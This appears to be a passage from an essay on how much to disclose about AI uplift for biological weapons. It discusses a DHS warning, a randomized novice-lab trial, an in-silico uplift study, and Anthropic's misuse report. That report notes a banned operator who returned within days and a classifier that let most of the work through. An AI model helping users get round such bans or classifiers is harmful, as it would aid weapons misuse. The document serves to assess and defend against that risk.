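The main claim in the Homeland Security report, for example, is public but still very hard to judge. Nextgov quotes the office's warning that AI tools may influence "the means, accessibility, or likelihood" of a successful attack. Almost any effect of any size would fit that description. The table lists what a reader would need to judge the claim, and which details officials could reasonably restrict.

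| What a reader needs | What the public accounts give | Publishable | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | AI tools in general; Callahan mentioned ChatGPT | Name, version, date and whether safeguards were on | An unfixed weakness and how to exploit it |
| Compared with what? | No stated comparison | Internet search, textbooks or help from an expert | Any classified material used in the comparison |
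| Which users? | "All actors", including hostile ones | Their number, education and laboratory experience | Intelligence about particular groups |
| Doing what? | Planning and carrying out attacks | The general kind of task and a harmless example | Full questions and answers about dangerous agents |
| How large an effect? | No figure | Success rates with and without AI, and the uncertainty | Results that identify the most useful step |

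Nearly everything a reader needs can be published. The office could have reported how much of a harmless stand-in task beginners completed using a named chatbot, compared with beginners using only the internet. An attacker would learn very little from that. But the office seems to have had no such experiment to report, so secrecy is probably not why it left this out.

Whether to name the model is the least clear-cut decision. The Frontier Model Forum would generally name a model that is already public, even at some risk, because outside experts could then help fix the problem. This works better for a model on a company's servers than for one that people have already downloaded.

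### A trial with 153 novices

A private research group has since run and published such an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

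The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without anyone to teach them. Their five tasks were proxies for the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used no dangerous pathogen and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

Three of the tasks formed the main test. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success slightly less likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

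This result does not prove that chatbots are harmless. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the main test. Because so few people in either group completed it, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

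Readers know about these weaknesses because the researchers published them, along with their analysis plan and code. The researchers also disclosed that they had lowered the passing mark for one task after the study ended, though before they knew which participants had used AI. Skeptics can judge whether that change matters, which they could not have done if an agency had only summarized the trial as "AI provides modest uplift".

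An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the board, even though under its own guidelines the detailed methods of such studies would generally stay within trusted networks. Approval was presumably easier because the materials were harmless and the result was mostly reassuring. It is unclear what the board would have done if AI had tripled the success rate. But the researchers had registered the trial publicly before it began, so people could at least have noticed if the results never appeared.

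*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), published the same month, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Those tasks were done on a computer, while Hong's participants had to make things work by hand. Both results fit Callahan's view that AI would help with ideas before it helped with physical production. An official who quoted only one of them could make AI look alarming or almost useless, so readers need to know what the participants were doing.

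### Anthropic's disclosure

Companies that find real misuse face a similar choice about what to reveal. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which disclosed the five biological cases that September, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. It said it was also withholding the specific agents and techniques, but it named the virus or virus family in the first three cases, so it presumably meant finer details.

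Part of the reason was fairness. The scientists may have meant no harm, and Anthropic worried that identifying them could put them in danger. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also mentions that the company was uncertain about their aims. The company said more about conventional weapons, placing three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen in the same document. Arguments about secrecy usually concern what an attacker might learn, but here the company was also protecting people who might be innocent.

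By the table's criteria, the disclosure describes the models well but their effects poorly. Anthropic named the two older models that one researcher had used for bird flu work, and explained that its safeguards had kept the most dangerous requests away from its stronger models. It judged the older models' help to be limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a newer model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. But the company gave no measured comparison with what the scientists could have done without Claude. Case studies rarely allow such a comparison, because nobody knows how the same project would have gone without the model.

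The company also had commercial reasons to look responsible. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that fall, and that the disclosure came two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The cases also support Anthropic's argument that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. But Anthropic also revealed embarrassing details that a company interested only in its image would probably have left out. One banned operator was back within days, and in two cases the company's biological classifier let most of the work through, as designed.

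Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other affected AI companies, so it used something like the Forum's levels of access. But it lacked the independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. The company wrote that a 30-day search of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" had found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An outside reviewer could have checked how the company distinguished ordinary from worrying work, and confirmed that the omitted details needed to stay secret, without naming any scientists.
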